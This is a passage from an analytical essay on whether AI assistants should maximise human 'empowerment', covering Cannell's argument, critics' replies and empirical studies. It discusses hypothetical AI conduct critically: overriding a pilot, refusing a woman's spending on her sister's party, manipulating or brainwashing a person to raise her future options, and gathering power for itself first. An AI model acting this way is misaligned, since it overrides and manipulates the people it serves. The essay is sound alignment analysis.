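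A harder problem arises once she has reached the hall. An agent with its own goal gathers options in order to use them, so it eventually enters one room and gives up the others. If an assistant's only objective is to empower her, that objective includes no point at which she should give up other options to use one.

### What happens as patience grows

Cannell's answer depends on the discount factor. In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he claims that for a wide class of values, as γ approaches 1,

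the plan that maximises Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ the plan that maximises Σ γᵗ V(wₜ)

where wₜ is the state of the world at time t, P measures a person's power in it and V measures how much she values it. In words, the more patient people are, the more closely a plan that maximises their power resembles the plan that is best by their own standards. If so, an AI could use P without ever learning V.

The two-door example can test this. Suppose the woman can wait in the hall for as long as she likes but gets nothing from waiting. She has three rooms to choose from while she waits and none once she has settled. The plan that maximises her power over time therefore keeps her in the hall forever, while the best plan by her own standards takes her straight to her favourite room. Both plans begin with the red door, but they differ after that however patient she is, whether the discount factor is 0.9 or 0.9999.

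The more patient she is, the less she loses by waiting. At a yearly discount factor of 0.99, spending ten years in the hall reduces the value of her favourite room by about 10 per cent, and at 0.999 by about 1 per cent. So if an AI builds up her options for ten years and then lets her use them, the result approaches the best she could have had as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The formula is a reasonable guide to a plan with a date for handing over, but it fails for one that maximises power at every moment.

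Elsewhere in the discussion, Cannell makes narrower claims that fit this reading. He says empowerment is a good guide only to the long-term part of what people value, beyond some reasonable cut-off. He also writes that the plans of altruistic, selfish and other agents look very similar at first and diverge later, depending on their discount factors and horizons. An unwelcome consequence is that even an AI that meant to help would begin by gathering power for itself. He concedes that the formula doesn't hold for everybody, and people who want to die are an obvious exception. Another commenter doubts that people have anything as tidy as V, because people are easily led into combinations of choices that leave them worse off.

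Even with a date for handing over, the argument works only if people can wait without losing too much. If the woman has a 10 per cent chance of dying each year and is otherwise perfectly patient, her effective discount factor is 0.9, and she would lose about 65 per cent of the value of her favourite room by spending ten years in the hall. The argument is therefore weakest for people near the end of their lives, such as a woman of eighty. Cannell agrees that death limits how patient an individual can be, but he mostly has in mind a future in which people have left their biological bodies and can live indefinitely, where the argument is strongest.

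### Why uncertainty about values favours options

Cannell also gives a reason for preferring options that doesn't depend on anyone's patience. People's values change, so an AI that tries to predict them will make errors, which compound the further ahead it looks. If it handles this uncertainty correctly, he argues, it will have almost no idea what people will want far in the future. It can then only prepare them for a very wide range of goals, which he considers equivalent to maximising their empowerment.

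We can put numbers on this with the same doors. The assistant now knows the woman's tastes exactly. She values the fourth room at 0.9, and the best room behind the red door at 0.6. But each year there is a 10 per cent chance that her tastes change completely, so that every room gets a new random value. If q is the chance that they haven't changed by the time she moves in, then

blue door = 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)

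red door = 0.6q + 0.75(1 − q)

The red door is better once q falls below about 0.45, which happens in the eighth year. So the assistant should go by what she likes now if she is moving next spring, but by the number of rooms if she is moving in ten years.

This fits Cannell's proposed compromise, in which an AI uses a learned model of people's values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He thinks short-term values are much easier to model than long-term ones, and he gives this division as the reason for the word "almost" in his title.

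But real values don't change like this. A woman of eighty may lose interest in travel, but she is unlikely to stop caring about warmth, pain or her daughter. If her most important wants are also the most stable, the assistant's knowledge of them stays useful for decades. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a complete change, q doesn't fall below 0.45 until the seventy-ninth year.

Complete ignorance is also hard to define. An assistant that gives each of the four rooms the same chance of being her favourite puts 75 per cent on the red door, which leads to three of them. If it instead treats the choice as one between company and solitude, because those three rooms share a kitchen, it puts 50 per cent on each door. Both approaches could be described as assuming nothing about her, but they divide the possibilities differently, and someone has to decide which division is right.

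I think the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use empowerment instead of learning what people want is that the assistant in this calculation never had empowerment as its objective. It was trying to give her the room she would value most, and from the eighth year onwards it kept her options open because it knew her tastes might change. Once she had moved in, it would have no reason to keep the other rooms available. Uncertainty gives an AI that serves people's preferences a good reason to protect their options, but it doesn't show that the options should replace the preferences. Anyone who wants to make that replacement has to argue that the AI's model of her preferences is too unreliable to use, or too dangerous to optimise.

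### Is empowerment hard to corrupt?

Cannell believes that optimising preferences directly is dangerous because, under Goodhart's law, a proxy for happiness stops tracking happiness when it is heavily optimised. He argues that empowerment avoids this problem because, as the planning horizon grows, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals merge into a "convergent golden path", which empowerment estimates directly. He therefore considers empowerment the most robust possible proxy, close to the median of all the goals an agent might have for itself. He adds that in experiments this convergence happens quickly compared with a human lifetime.

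An AI that heavily optimises a person's reported happiness can leave her reporting bliss and unable to do anything else. If it heavily optimises her real options instead, it can't leave her dead, drugged or locked in, because each of these would lower the score. She keeps some ability to object to whatever else goes wrong and to put it right, which few other proxies ensure.

But being near the median of all goals doesn't make empowerment a good proxy for her goals. For one woman in four, counting the rooms ranks the doors in the wrong order. The odds improve as the red door leads to more rooms. With 99 rooms behind it, counting would be wrong for only one woman in a hundred. The odds get worse if she already values a particular room highly. If the fourth room is next to her sister's and worth 0.95 to her, it takes at least 20 rooms of unknown value to outweigh it.

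Even when more options really are better, bits of empowerment are a poor guide to how much better.

| Rooms to choose from | Average value of her favourite | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.17 bits |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 bits |
| 999 | 0.999 | 9.96 bits |

Going from one room to nine adds 0.4 to what she can expect. Going from 99 to 999 adds only 0.009, but it raises her empowerment by slightly more bits. An assistant that maximised bits would sacrifice as much of her comfort for the second change as for the first. This hardly matters on a small scale, since the early gains are real, but it matters when a powerful system keeps maximising, which is the situation Goodhart's law is about.

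The estimate itself can also fail. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* described an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts everything she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe, so she has enormous channel capacity but, as with the board of useless switches, can't bring about anything she wants. Cannell's general answer to bad approximations is that designers are less likely to use them, and that they would hamper a selfish AI just as much. A selfish AI would gain nothing from sitting in front of such a box, but only because it would notice that it wasn't getting what it wanted. The woman's assistant couldn't notice this on her behalf, because it has no information about what she wants.

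The claim that empowerment resists Goodhart's law is therefore most plausible for an ideal measure that counts only the options a person can understand and use, and weights them by how much they might matter to her. To build such a measure, designers would have to do much of the modeling of her values that they had chosen to avoid.

### Do people want empowerment for itself?

This gap between options and values would be small if people mostly valued options. Klyubin and colleagues suggested something like this when they introduced empowerment. A bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money, and success gives each of them more ways to act. Salge and colleagues later called this idea the *behavioural empowerment hypothesis*. It holds that evolution produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal.

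Cannell explains why evolution might have made people want more options. Natural selection favors people who leave more descendants, but a human brain can't plan for descendants directly. It runs through about 100 cycles of neural activity a second, so someone who has a child at 32 does so after roughly 100 billion cycles, which is much too far ahead to simulate. Having more options helps with nearly everything along the way, so a desire for options could serve instead. Cannell derives curiosity, fun, and the desire for knowledge and status from this desire. His main exceptions are sex and the love and altruism that tie people to their families and allies.

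Some evidence for this comes from games. Cannell cites work by Matusch, Ba and Hafner as showing that empowerment and related quantities explain people's play better than the score does, even in games that keep score. Brändle and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who start with four elements and combine them to make hundreds of objects. Players tried to make combinations that would work, but they also favoured objects that they could use to make many others. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without meaningful names, so players seem to have relied on their knowledge of the world to judge which objects would be useful.

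These findings support the claim that people are sensitive to options and can estimate them quite well. They are weaker evidence that people want options for their own sake. Players can do little in Little Alchemy 2 except make new objects, so a player who cared only about making as many as possible would also look for objects that lead to more. A better test would be a game in which players had to give up something they enjoyed for options they would never use.

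In the comments on the essay, Byrnes objected that the hypothesis can mean two things. Either people are born wanting empowerment and learn that status and curiosity are ways to get it, or they are born wanting status and fun, and these desires evolved because they tended to lead to empowerment. Byrnes rejected the first account because people and animals play and explore long before they have any reason to think it will be useful, so he took them to want fun for its own sake. Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second, because empowerment is too complex for a brain to calculate and evolution had to rely on approximations.

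That reply removes most of the support the hypothesis could give his proposal. If fun evolved because it led to more options, this explains why the woman enjoys her weekly card game, but she still wants the card game itself. Similarly, sex evolved because it led to children, but people who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want. Another commenter compared Cannell's view to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory that people enjoy what they can compress in surprising ways. Music is compressible, but an AI that maximised surprising compressibility wouldn't produce music, because other things would score higher. Fun and friendship likewise give people more options than boredom and loneliness do, but they are unlikely to be the best way to get options, so an assistant that looked for the best way might replace the card game with a course in contract law.

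## What have assistants built to empower people done in experiments?

Since 2020, researchers have built several assistants that try to increase a person's options without knowing their goal. The early ones worked in grid worlds and video games, and a more recent one suggests code to programmers. They are far simpler than the assistant in the elderly woman's house, but their results show when adding options helps people and when it hinders them.

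### Freeing a trapped person

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) began with a simulated person who walks straight towards a goal on a small grid, with heavy blocks penning her in. The assistant can push a block to any free neighbouring square. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. It estimates her empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible sequences of moves and counting the different arrangements they lead to.

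The rival assistants used *goal inference*. They kept a list of possible goals and updated the probability of each one as the person moved. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals. These are the results when four blocks trapped the person in the middle of the grid:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
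| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually pushed a block onto the real goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, and both stayed there until time ran out. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but the person took almost twice as many steps with it as with good inference.

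The test makes goal inference look more fragile than it needs to be, because a real person would have pointed at the block or shouted. It also favors an assistant that counts options, because the person is trapped, her goal could be anywhere, and moving the blocks has no downside for her. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is the better method when the possible goals are few and known. They suggest combining the two methods, since an assistant that switched to empowerment when the person stopped moving would have cleared the block.

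### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues then tested the idea on real people. In the video game Lunar Lander, a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which most people find extremely difficult. A software copilot receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, along with the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It can replace the player's command with its own.

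The craft moves continuously, so counting distinct outcomes makes little sense. The copilot instead simulates ten random flights from the current position and uses the variance of their end points as a proxy for empowerment. This is a crude measure. Two possible end points at −10 and 10 have a variance of 100, while eleven spaced evenly from −5 to 5 have a variance of only 10, though they offer far more choice. Variance also can't distinguish a craft that the player can steer from one that the wind blows about.

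The copilot was also trained on more than empowerment. Its main reward came from the game, for landing at the right spot, and the researchers added empowerment as a bonus with a weight of 0.001. They compared it with a copilot trained without the bonus. The experiment therefore tests whether a little empowerment improves an assistant that is already rewarded for the right outcome, which is a much more modest proposal than Cannell's.

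The researchers first paired the copilots with imperfect simulated pilots and averaged the results over ten training runs. A pilot that chose the wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of flights when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the copilot trained with the bonus. For a pilot that often repeated its previous command, the bonus made almost no difference, with success rates of 37.3 per cent with it and 38.4 per cent without it.

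Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). Their average rating for having enough control was higher too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of questions asked. Players' comments suggest that the copilot slowed and steadied the craft but left them with less control over the side thrusters.

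With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot "tends to override the pilot and focus only on hovering in the air". A hovering craft can still go in any direction, unlike one that has landed.

One reader of Cannell's essay took the hovering copilot as evidence that empowerment isn't a safe quantity to maximise. The players wanted to land, but landing used up their options, so a copilot that gave enough weight to options prevented them from landing. Cannell replied that the copilot worked with the right settings, and that the game is too short for the best plans for different goals to converge. In a more realistic version, the fuel would run out, a crash would kill the pilot, and a pilot who landed safely could continue the mission for years. The plan that maximised empowerment would then include a safe landing.

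Cannell is right that a longer horizon would end the hovering, but the craft might still not land when the pilot wants it to. Suppose hovering gives the pilot 4 bits of empowerment per minute, being on the ground gives 2, and the fuel lasts 100 minutes. Over 1,000 minutes, landing immediately gives 2,000 bits, while hovering for 99 minutes and then landing gives 396 + 1,802, or 2,198, so the copilot waits until the tank is nearly empty. It would land immediately only if the ground offered more options than the air. The reader also objected that an assistant with too long a horizon would never let you spend your money.

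### Opening doors and getting in the way

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer and colleagues trained assistants to help another program, which they call the leader. The assistants could observe the leader but weren't given its goal. Their reward depended on how much choice the leader had, which the researchers estimated mainly from how many states it could reach within a set number of steps.

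On small grids with doors and dead ends, an assistant with a long enough horizon learned to open a door for the leader, but one with a short horizon could block the leader's way. A leader can reach 13 squares in two steps from the middle of an open floor, but only five from the middle of a narrow passage. An assistant that looks only two steps ahead therefore treats entering the passage as a loss of choice and has a reason to keep the leader out, even if the passage leads to a much larger room. It would have to look further ahead to count the squares in that room.

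Franzmeyer and colleagues also used a foraging game and a game of tag, in which the leader has to escape from pursuers. In tag, the assistant learned to protect the leader, though its reward made no reference to pursuers. It did at least as well as an assistant trained directly to keep the leader from being caught. A leader surrounded by pursuers has few places to go, so in this game protecting the leader's choices largely means protecting the leader. No people took part in any of these experiments.

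### Learning what a person's actions change

Both of these projects estimated options by looking at possible futures. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) instead used learned summaries of what tends to follow each of the person's actions. Suppose that, based on these summaries, the situation that followed had an 80 per cent chance given her action, but only 20 per cent when her action is ignored. Her action made the situation four times as likely, so the assistant gets a reward of log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

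Myers and colleagues call the quantity that this estimates *effective empowerment*. Unlike Klyubin and colleagues' original measure, it depends on the person's habits. This keeps the assistant from filling the house with switches that the elderly woman never touches. But if she always drinks tea at four o'clock, keeping coffee in the cupboard doesn't raise the assistant's score. In principle, the assistant could even raise its score by making her habits less regular.

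The researchers returned to Du and colleagues' grid, added more blocks, and averaged the results over 20 runs. With two blocks, the new method and *AvE* eventually performed equally well, though the new method learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did much better, and *AvE* did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Here too, a version that took whichever action was most empowering at that moment performed far worse than one that also considered later empowerment.

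They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant saw an image of the kitchen and the other cook's actions, but had no information about what the other cook was trying to make. A program that imitated recorded play took the person's part. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
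| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by between 21 and 40 per cent. Its lead over reward inference, which tries to learn what the other cook wants, is less impressive because reward inference scored far below the random assistant in the cramped room. This version of reward inference was therefore doing harm, and a better one might have beaten the new method.

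In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant once left a nearly full pot alone. Instead, it waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another onion to that pot. Filling the nearly full pot might have produced soup sooner, but following the other cook's lead gave that cook's choice of pot a larger effect.

Myers and colleagues also proved a result that connects empowerment to what a person wants:

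√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is her effective empowerment, J is her average reward across all the goals she might have (on a scale from 0 to 1), β is how reliably she picks the better option, and e is about 2.718. If β is 10 and E is 1, her average reward is at least 0.27. Because this is only a minimum, an assistant that gives her more empowerment than another may still leave her with less reward. The proof also assumes a long enough horizon, goals spread evenly over every situation, and a world where she could eventually reach any situation from where she started. The last assumption excludes irreversible losses, which an assistant most needs to avoid.

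### Finishing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then write too much, building on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

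Their method cuts a finished program at a random point and gives the assistant only the text before the cut. A language model that isn't told what problem the program solves then estimates the probability of each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the real continuation, one at a time, and multiplies these probabilities together. The researchers keep the longest opening part of the continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write this part and then stop, without needing anyone to rate its suggestions.

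The same method could help the elderly woman answer an invitation. Suppose she writes back, "I would like to decline", and the model gives her words these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| would | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| like | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| to | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| decline | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.80, roughly the one used in the simulated experiments, the training example ends at "to", so the assistant learns to leave the next word to her. The study with real programmers used a threshold of about 0.06. The example would then include "decline", and the assistant would learn to write the decision for her. The researchers chose this looser threshold because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. Text that meets it can still be fairly predictable, since twelve tokens that are each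 80 per cent likely have a combined probability of about 0.07.

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on solutions to 4,138 problems from programming contests. Another model had written the solutions, so even the "human" text in training came from a machine. They tested the assistants on 554 new problems with a simulated programmer, which could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the best result that any of the other training methods or untrained assistants achieved:

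| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empowerment method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method performed best in all six pairings, but one of the gains is small enough that it could be due to chance. The average improvement of 192 per cent reported in the abstract is relative to a weaker alternative. Against the best alternative in each pairing, the improvement ranges from 10 to 151 per cent. An assistant trained to stop at random points did much worse in the pairings where the researchers tried it, which suggests that it matters where an assistant stops.

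The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of stopping early. The simulated programmer couldn't change code after adding it to the program, so a single bad suggestion could ruin a solution, whereas real programmers delete code they don't like. The researchers also don't report how many problems the simulated programmer solved without an assistant, so the results don't show whether an assistant helped or only did less damage than the others.

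### What programmers preferred

Eighteen people took part in the study with real programmers. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player who walks around a grid and dies on touching lava. They spent up to 25 minutes on the problem without help and then up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a language model trained with the empowerment method, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

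| | Empowerment method | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

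If participants had no preference, there would be only about a 1.5 per cent chance of at least 14 of the 18 choosing the empowerment assistant. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted a larger share of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, but fewer in total (about 17 each, against 21) because it made fewer. They also had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore (about 191, against 312).

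Participants may therefore have liked the assistant because it interrupted them less, whether or not it stopped at the right moments. To test this, researchers could compare it with an assistant that made equally few, equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points. The results cover what participants preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved the problem more often. Participants had also already worked on the same problem for up to 25 minutes, so many had probably made the important decisions before either assistant appeared.

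### Is completing predictable text still empowerment?

There is a good argument that an assistant empowers a programmer by filling in routine code. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, of which 180 are routine and 20 are choices between two equally good alternatives. A programmer who types everything makes about two of these choices in her first 20 tokens, enough to pick out one of four programs. If the assistant fills in the routine parts, she can make all 20 choices with the same 20 tokens, enough to pick out one of about a million programs. Her empowerment over a fixed number of actions rises from about 2 bits to 20.

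But the method doesn't calculate this. Ellis and colleagues show that the unpredictability of a person's next token sets an upper limit on how much that token can influence the future. By this measure, the person loses little when the assistant writes a predictable token for her. But an unpredictable token may also have no influence. Even if the woman's choice between "Kind regards" and "Best wishes" is hard to predict, nothing depends on it, so an assistant that stops there to let her choose wastes a little of her time.

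The more serious mistakes happen when an important choice is easy to predict. If the woman has accepted 97 of her last 100 hospital appointments, the assistant will write "accept" even on the day she has good reason to refuse. She can delete the word if she notices it. The method measures only how predictable the text is and doesn't estimate what will happen next, so it can't detect that this word matters more than the choice of sign-off.

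The assistant also depends heavily on knowledge of what people usually want, even though nobody tells it the programmer's goal. A language model can recognise routine code only because it has learned from a lot of code that people wrote for their own purposes. So the method is best understood as text prediction with a rule for when to stop. The rule has a sensible motive, but the results provide little evidence about an assistant that calculates a person's options and acts to increase them.

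More recent work does maximise a measure of options in a richer setting, but for the agent itself. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats empowerment as the number of skills an agent could carry out from its present situation, so the agent seeks situations where it could carry out more of them. In the survival game Crafter, this led to behaviour such as building a house. The result supports Cannell's expectation that capable agents can learn to estimate their own power. Counting only skills that someone has would also avoid giving the woman credit for a Rubik's cube she can't solve. But her assistant would have to learn which skills she has, while these agents only had to learn about their own.

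### Short tasks and fixed goals

The longest of these tasks lasted minutes, but the argument for empowerment is strongest over years. If the lander game is too short for its failures to count against empowerment, as Cannell replied, it is also too short for the higher landing rate to count as evidence that plans for different goals converge. Harm may also take longer to appear than these experiments lasted. Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations with Claude, recommend following people across many sessions to see whether small losses of control add up, and interviewing them about whether they feel empowered.

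In most of the experiments, the assistant also had only one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can reduce a bystander's control. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that accounts for how power is shared among people.

In every case, the researchers chose the goal in advance: reaching a square, landing between the flags, making soup or passing a set of tests. This let them measure whether an assistant could help without being told the goal. But the goals stayed the same throughout, so if a player found she would rather fly around than land, her attempt would have counted as a failure. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the assistants would help people who are still working out what they want.

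## When does having more options conflict with what people want?

The woman decides to spend £2,000 of her £20,000 savings on a birthday party for her sister. An assistant that serves her preferences books the hall, but one that maximises her options has a reason to object, because she could use the money for many other things. Similarly, the copilot hovered when its player wanted to land.

### Saving and never spending

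Charlie Steiner, a reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, objected that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell accepts that his proposal favours saving over spending, but he gives several replies to the objection.

A lot of spending converts one kind of power into another. Suppose the assistant measures the options that the woman's savings give her as log₂ of the amount. Spending 2,000 of her 20,000 on the party then reduces her options by log₂(20,000/18,000), or about 0.15 bits. If the party also raises the number of friends she can call on from eight to nine, she gains log₂(9/8), or about 0.17 bits, and the assistant approves. But suppose her sister is dying and no new friends will come. The party then adds nothing to what the woman can do afterwards, so the assistant refuses to pay for the last birthday the sisters will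 have together. Cannell concedes that some spending is pure enjoyment, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home. He expects this to matter less once people have left their biological bodies and can have any pleasure for free, but that doesn't resolve the conflict for people who still have to pay.

He also suggests matching the AI's discount factor to the person's, so that it would give up some options in the distant future for more options soon. This could help her choose between a car now and a larger pension later. Matching discount factors can't justify the meal, which gives her no options at any date. If the meal lowers her empowerment by 0.01 bits in every later year, the total loss is 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) bits, which is positive for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.09 bits when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 bits when γ is 0.5.

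Cannell's more promising answer is his compromise between learned values and empowerment. In its simplest form, the assistant would maximise

(what she values over the next T years) + w × (her empowerment after T years)

The party now has value in itself. If she values it at 3 points and it reduces her empowerment by 0.15 bits, the assistant accepts that loss as long as w, the number of points a bit is worth, is below about 20. Someone has to choose both w and T.

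One critic doubted that T would be easy to choose, and pointed out that a fixed number of years gives odd results for benefits that arrive just after the cutoff. Suppose T is five years, and the woman would like an apple tree that first bears fruit after six. The assistant counts the price of the tree but not the pleasure of the apples. If she asks again next year, the apples will still be six years away, so the assistant never plants the tree. Raising T to seven years would fix this, but the assistant would then have to predict what she will enjoy at eighty-seven, which is the kind of prediction the proposal was meant to avoid.

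In a later exchange with Byrnes, Cannell suggested a fixed date instead. For example, an AI could aim to make people as empowered as possible in 2048 and not care how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that such an AI would have no reason to stop people from using their power after the fixed date. A rolling objective has no such date, and Byrnes said that an AI that always wants people to have power later never wants them to have it now, because they could use it up.

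The fixed date is the best of these replies to the hoarding objection, but until then the assistant still has a reason to resist every party, and a woman of eighty may not live that long.

### Commitments

The critic who questioned the cut-off also argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences, even if this leaves them with fewer options. His examples were tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree.

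Cannell answered that the tourists are converting money into knowledge and a good story to tell their friends. This is fairly convincing for the submarine, since the passengers would presumably welcome an exit if one were possible. It doesn't work for the protester, who needs to be hard to move. A robot that loosened her knots would give her an option but spoil the protest. Similarly, an assistant that kept a spare flat ready for one spouse, in case the marriage failed, would give that spouse more options but give the other a good reason to worry.

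Some commitments do increase a person's empowerment, because other people respond to them. A bank will lend someone the price of a house only if she can't walk away from the debt. The elderly woman might ask her bank to block any transfer above £500 unless her daughter agrees. This removes some of her options, but it also stops a fraudster on the telephone from getting her to send him her savings. An assistant that modelled the fraudster well could recommend the limit on grounds of empowerment alone. But empowerment would give it no reason to support her promise to visit a friend every Sunday whatever else comes up, if she values the promise for its own sake.

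The critic considered adding a component that detects when someone intends to commit to a goal and switches the AI from widening her options to helping her reach that goal. He thought this would also be problematic, because the AI would have to distinguish a settled decision from an impulse or a decision that a salesman pressured her into. The daughter can often tell the difference because she knows what her mother cares about and how she behaves under pressure.

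The dispute is most serious over people who wish to die. Death reduces empowerment to zero, so an AI that maximised empowerment would always oppose the wish. Cannell counts this in favour of empowerment as an objective, because he thinks an ideal guardian who acted on what people would want after full reflection would oppose the wish too. He imagines a man who becomes suicidal only because a chance event has damaged his brain. The man would have wanted someone to prevent this, and would probably still accept a treatment that removed the despair. Cannell argues more generally that such wishes come from suffering, and that most people would choose relief over death if they believed relief was possible.

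This is a strong argument for helping people in a crisis, when the wish often passes and treatment exists. It is weaker for a patient near the end of an incurable illness, because it depends on relief that may not be available. Another reader replied that several countries permit euthanasia and that it can sometimes be the moral choice. Suppose the woman, after long talks with her doctor and her daughter, signs a statement refusing resuscitation if her heart stops. An ideal guardian would at least have to consider her reasons. The empowerment calculation gives the same result for her as for the man with the injury, so the fact that it matches the guardian's judgment in his case is poor evidence that it would in hers.

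### Changing the person to suit the objective

An AI could also leave a person's options alone and change what she does with them. Byrnes compared two cases. In one, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to the person on Tuesday to use for the rest of her life. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday onwards she gathers resources more effectively herself. Byrnes couldn't see how an empowerment formula would distinguish the first case, which is good, from the second, which is bad.

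Klyubin and colleagues' formula does distinguish the gift from the brainwashing on Tuesday. It covers everything the person could do, whatever her inclinations, so making her more ambitious doesn't raise her score that day. But her ambition affects what she does on Tuesday, and therefore what she can do in later years. Suppose the gift gives her 1 extra bit of empowerment in each of the next ten years, for a total of 10. The brainwashing adds nothing in the first year, 0.3 bits in the second, 0.6 in the third and so on, for a total of 13.5. An AI that maximizes her total empowerment over the ten years would choose to brainwash her.

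Cannell replied that an AI more capable than any human could create wealth for her more easily than it could turn her into someone who creates it. That may be true, but the AI could do both. Cannell writes in his essay that using clever words to influence people towards greater future empowerment seems like "fairly low hanging fruit". The woman's assistant might therefore remark every evening on how much she could save by giving up her card game. Cannell also denies that the AI would want to change anyone's long-term goals, though he grants that it might want to make people more patient. For a woman of eighty, that could mean persuading her to put off everything she enjoys until it was too late.

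His second reply is about identity. To calculate the woman's future empowerment, the AI has to find her in the futures it predicts, so it can't replace her with somebody else, whose options wouldn't count as hers. Steiner answered that an AI would work around this requirement by looking for the most powerful future being that still passed as her by whatever test it used. If the test required her to keep nine of her ten most important traits, the AI would remove whichever one limited her options most, perhaps her generosity. A stricter test might prevent this, but people change a good deal in ordinary life, and a test that allowed her to learn from a bereavement would probably also allow an AI to change her.

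Cannell expects any changes to be mostly in people's long-term interest. He thinks fun comes from the desire for options, so an AI that empowered people would probably preserve it, at least in moderation. Byrnes replies that Goodhart's law applies to fun and friendship too. He imagines a future system of automatically enforced contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. People who used it and no longer felt friendship might be more empowered, but Byrnes would still want those feelings to survive.

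Cannell's last reply is that human values drift anyway, and that the values furthest from empowerment are the least stable, so locking them in could be disastrous. Byrnes answered that these values also determine what sort of future people get, and that we care how they change. Steiner compared changing one's values to water running downhill. Some processes lead to a nearby pond and others to the ocean, and the problem with the ocean is that too many rivers end there. An AI that aimed only to empower people would lead a kind person and a cruel one to the same place. Cannell thought the water should run the other way, from a narrow set of useful means to many different futures.

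Cannell is right that an AI shouldn't freeze anyone's present tastes, but a forecast that a value will change doesn't give the AI a reason to remove it. The woman might calmly accept losing interest in cards next year, but strongly object to an assistant that talked her out of them. Cannell's replies on identity and drift would help if the AI already had a reason to respect how she changes by herself, but the empowerment score doesn't provide one.

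### Which options count?

Economists and philosophers were debating the value of having options long before anyone proposed it as an objective for AI. They often call the set of options a person can choose from a menu, or *opportunity set*, and ask what makes one menu better than another.

David Kreps (1979) studied people who prefer larger menus because they aren't sure what they will want later. He showed that if their preferences between menus satisfy certain conditions, they behave as if they were imagining several possible future tastes and picking the best item for each. Say the woman is booking lunch for next week and has an even chance of feeling well. Fish is worth 10 to her if she is well and 2 if she isn't. Soup is worth 4 if she is well and 8 if she isn't. Either dish alone is worth 6 on average. A menu with both is worth (10 + 8)/2, or 9, so flexibility adds 3. A second fish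 dish that she would always like less than the first adds nothing.

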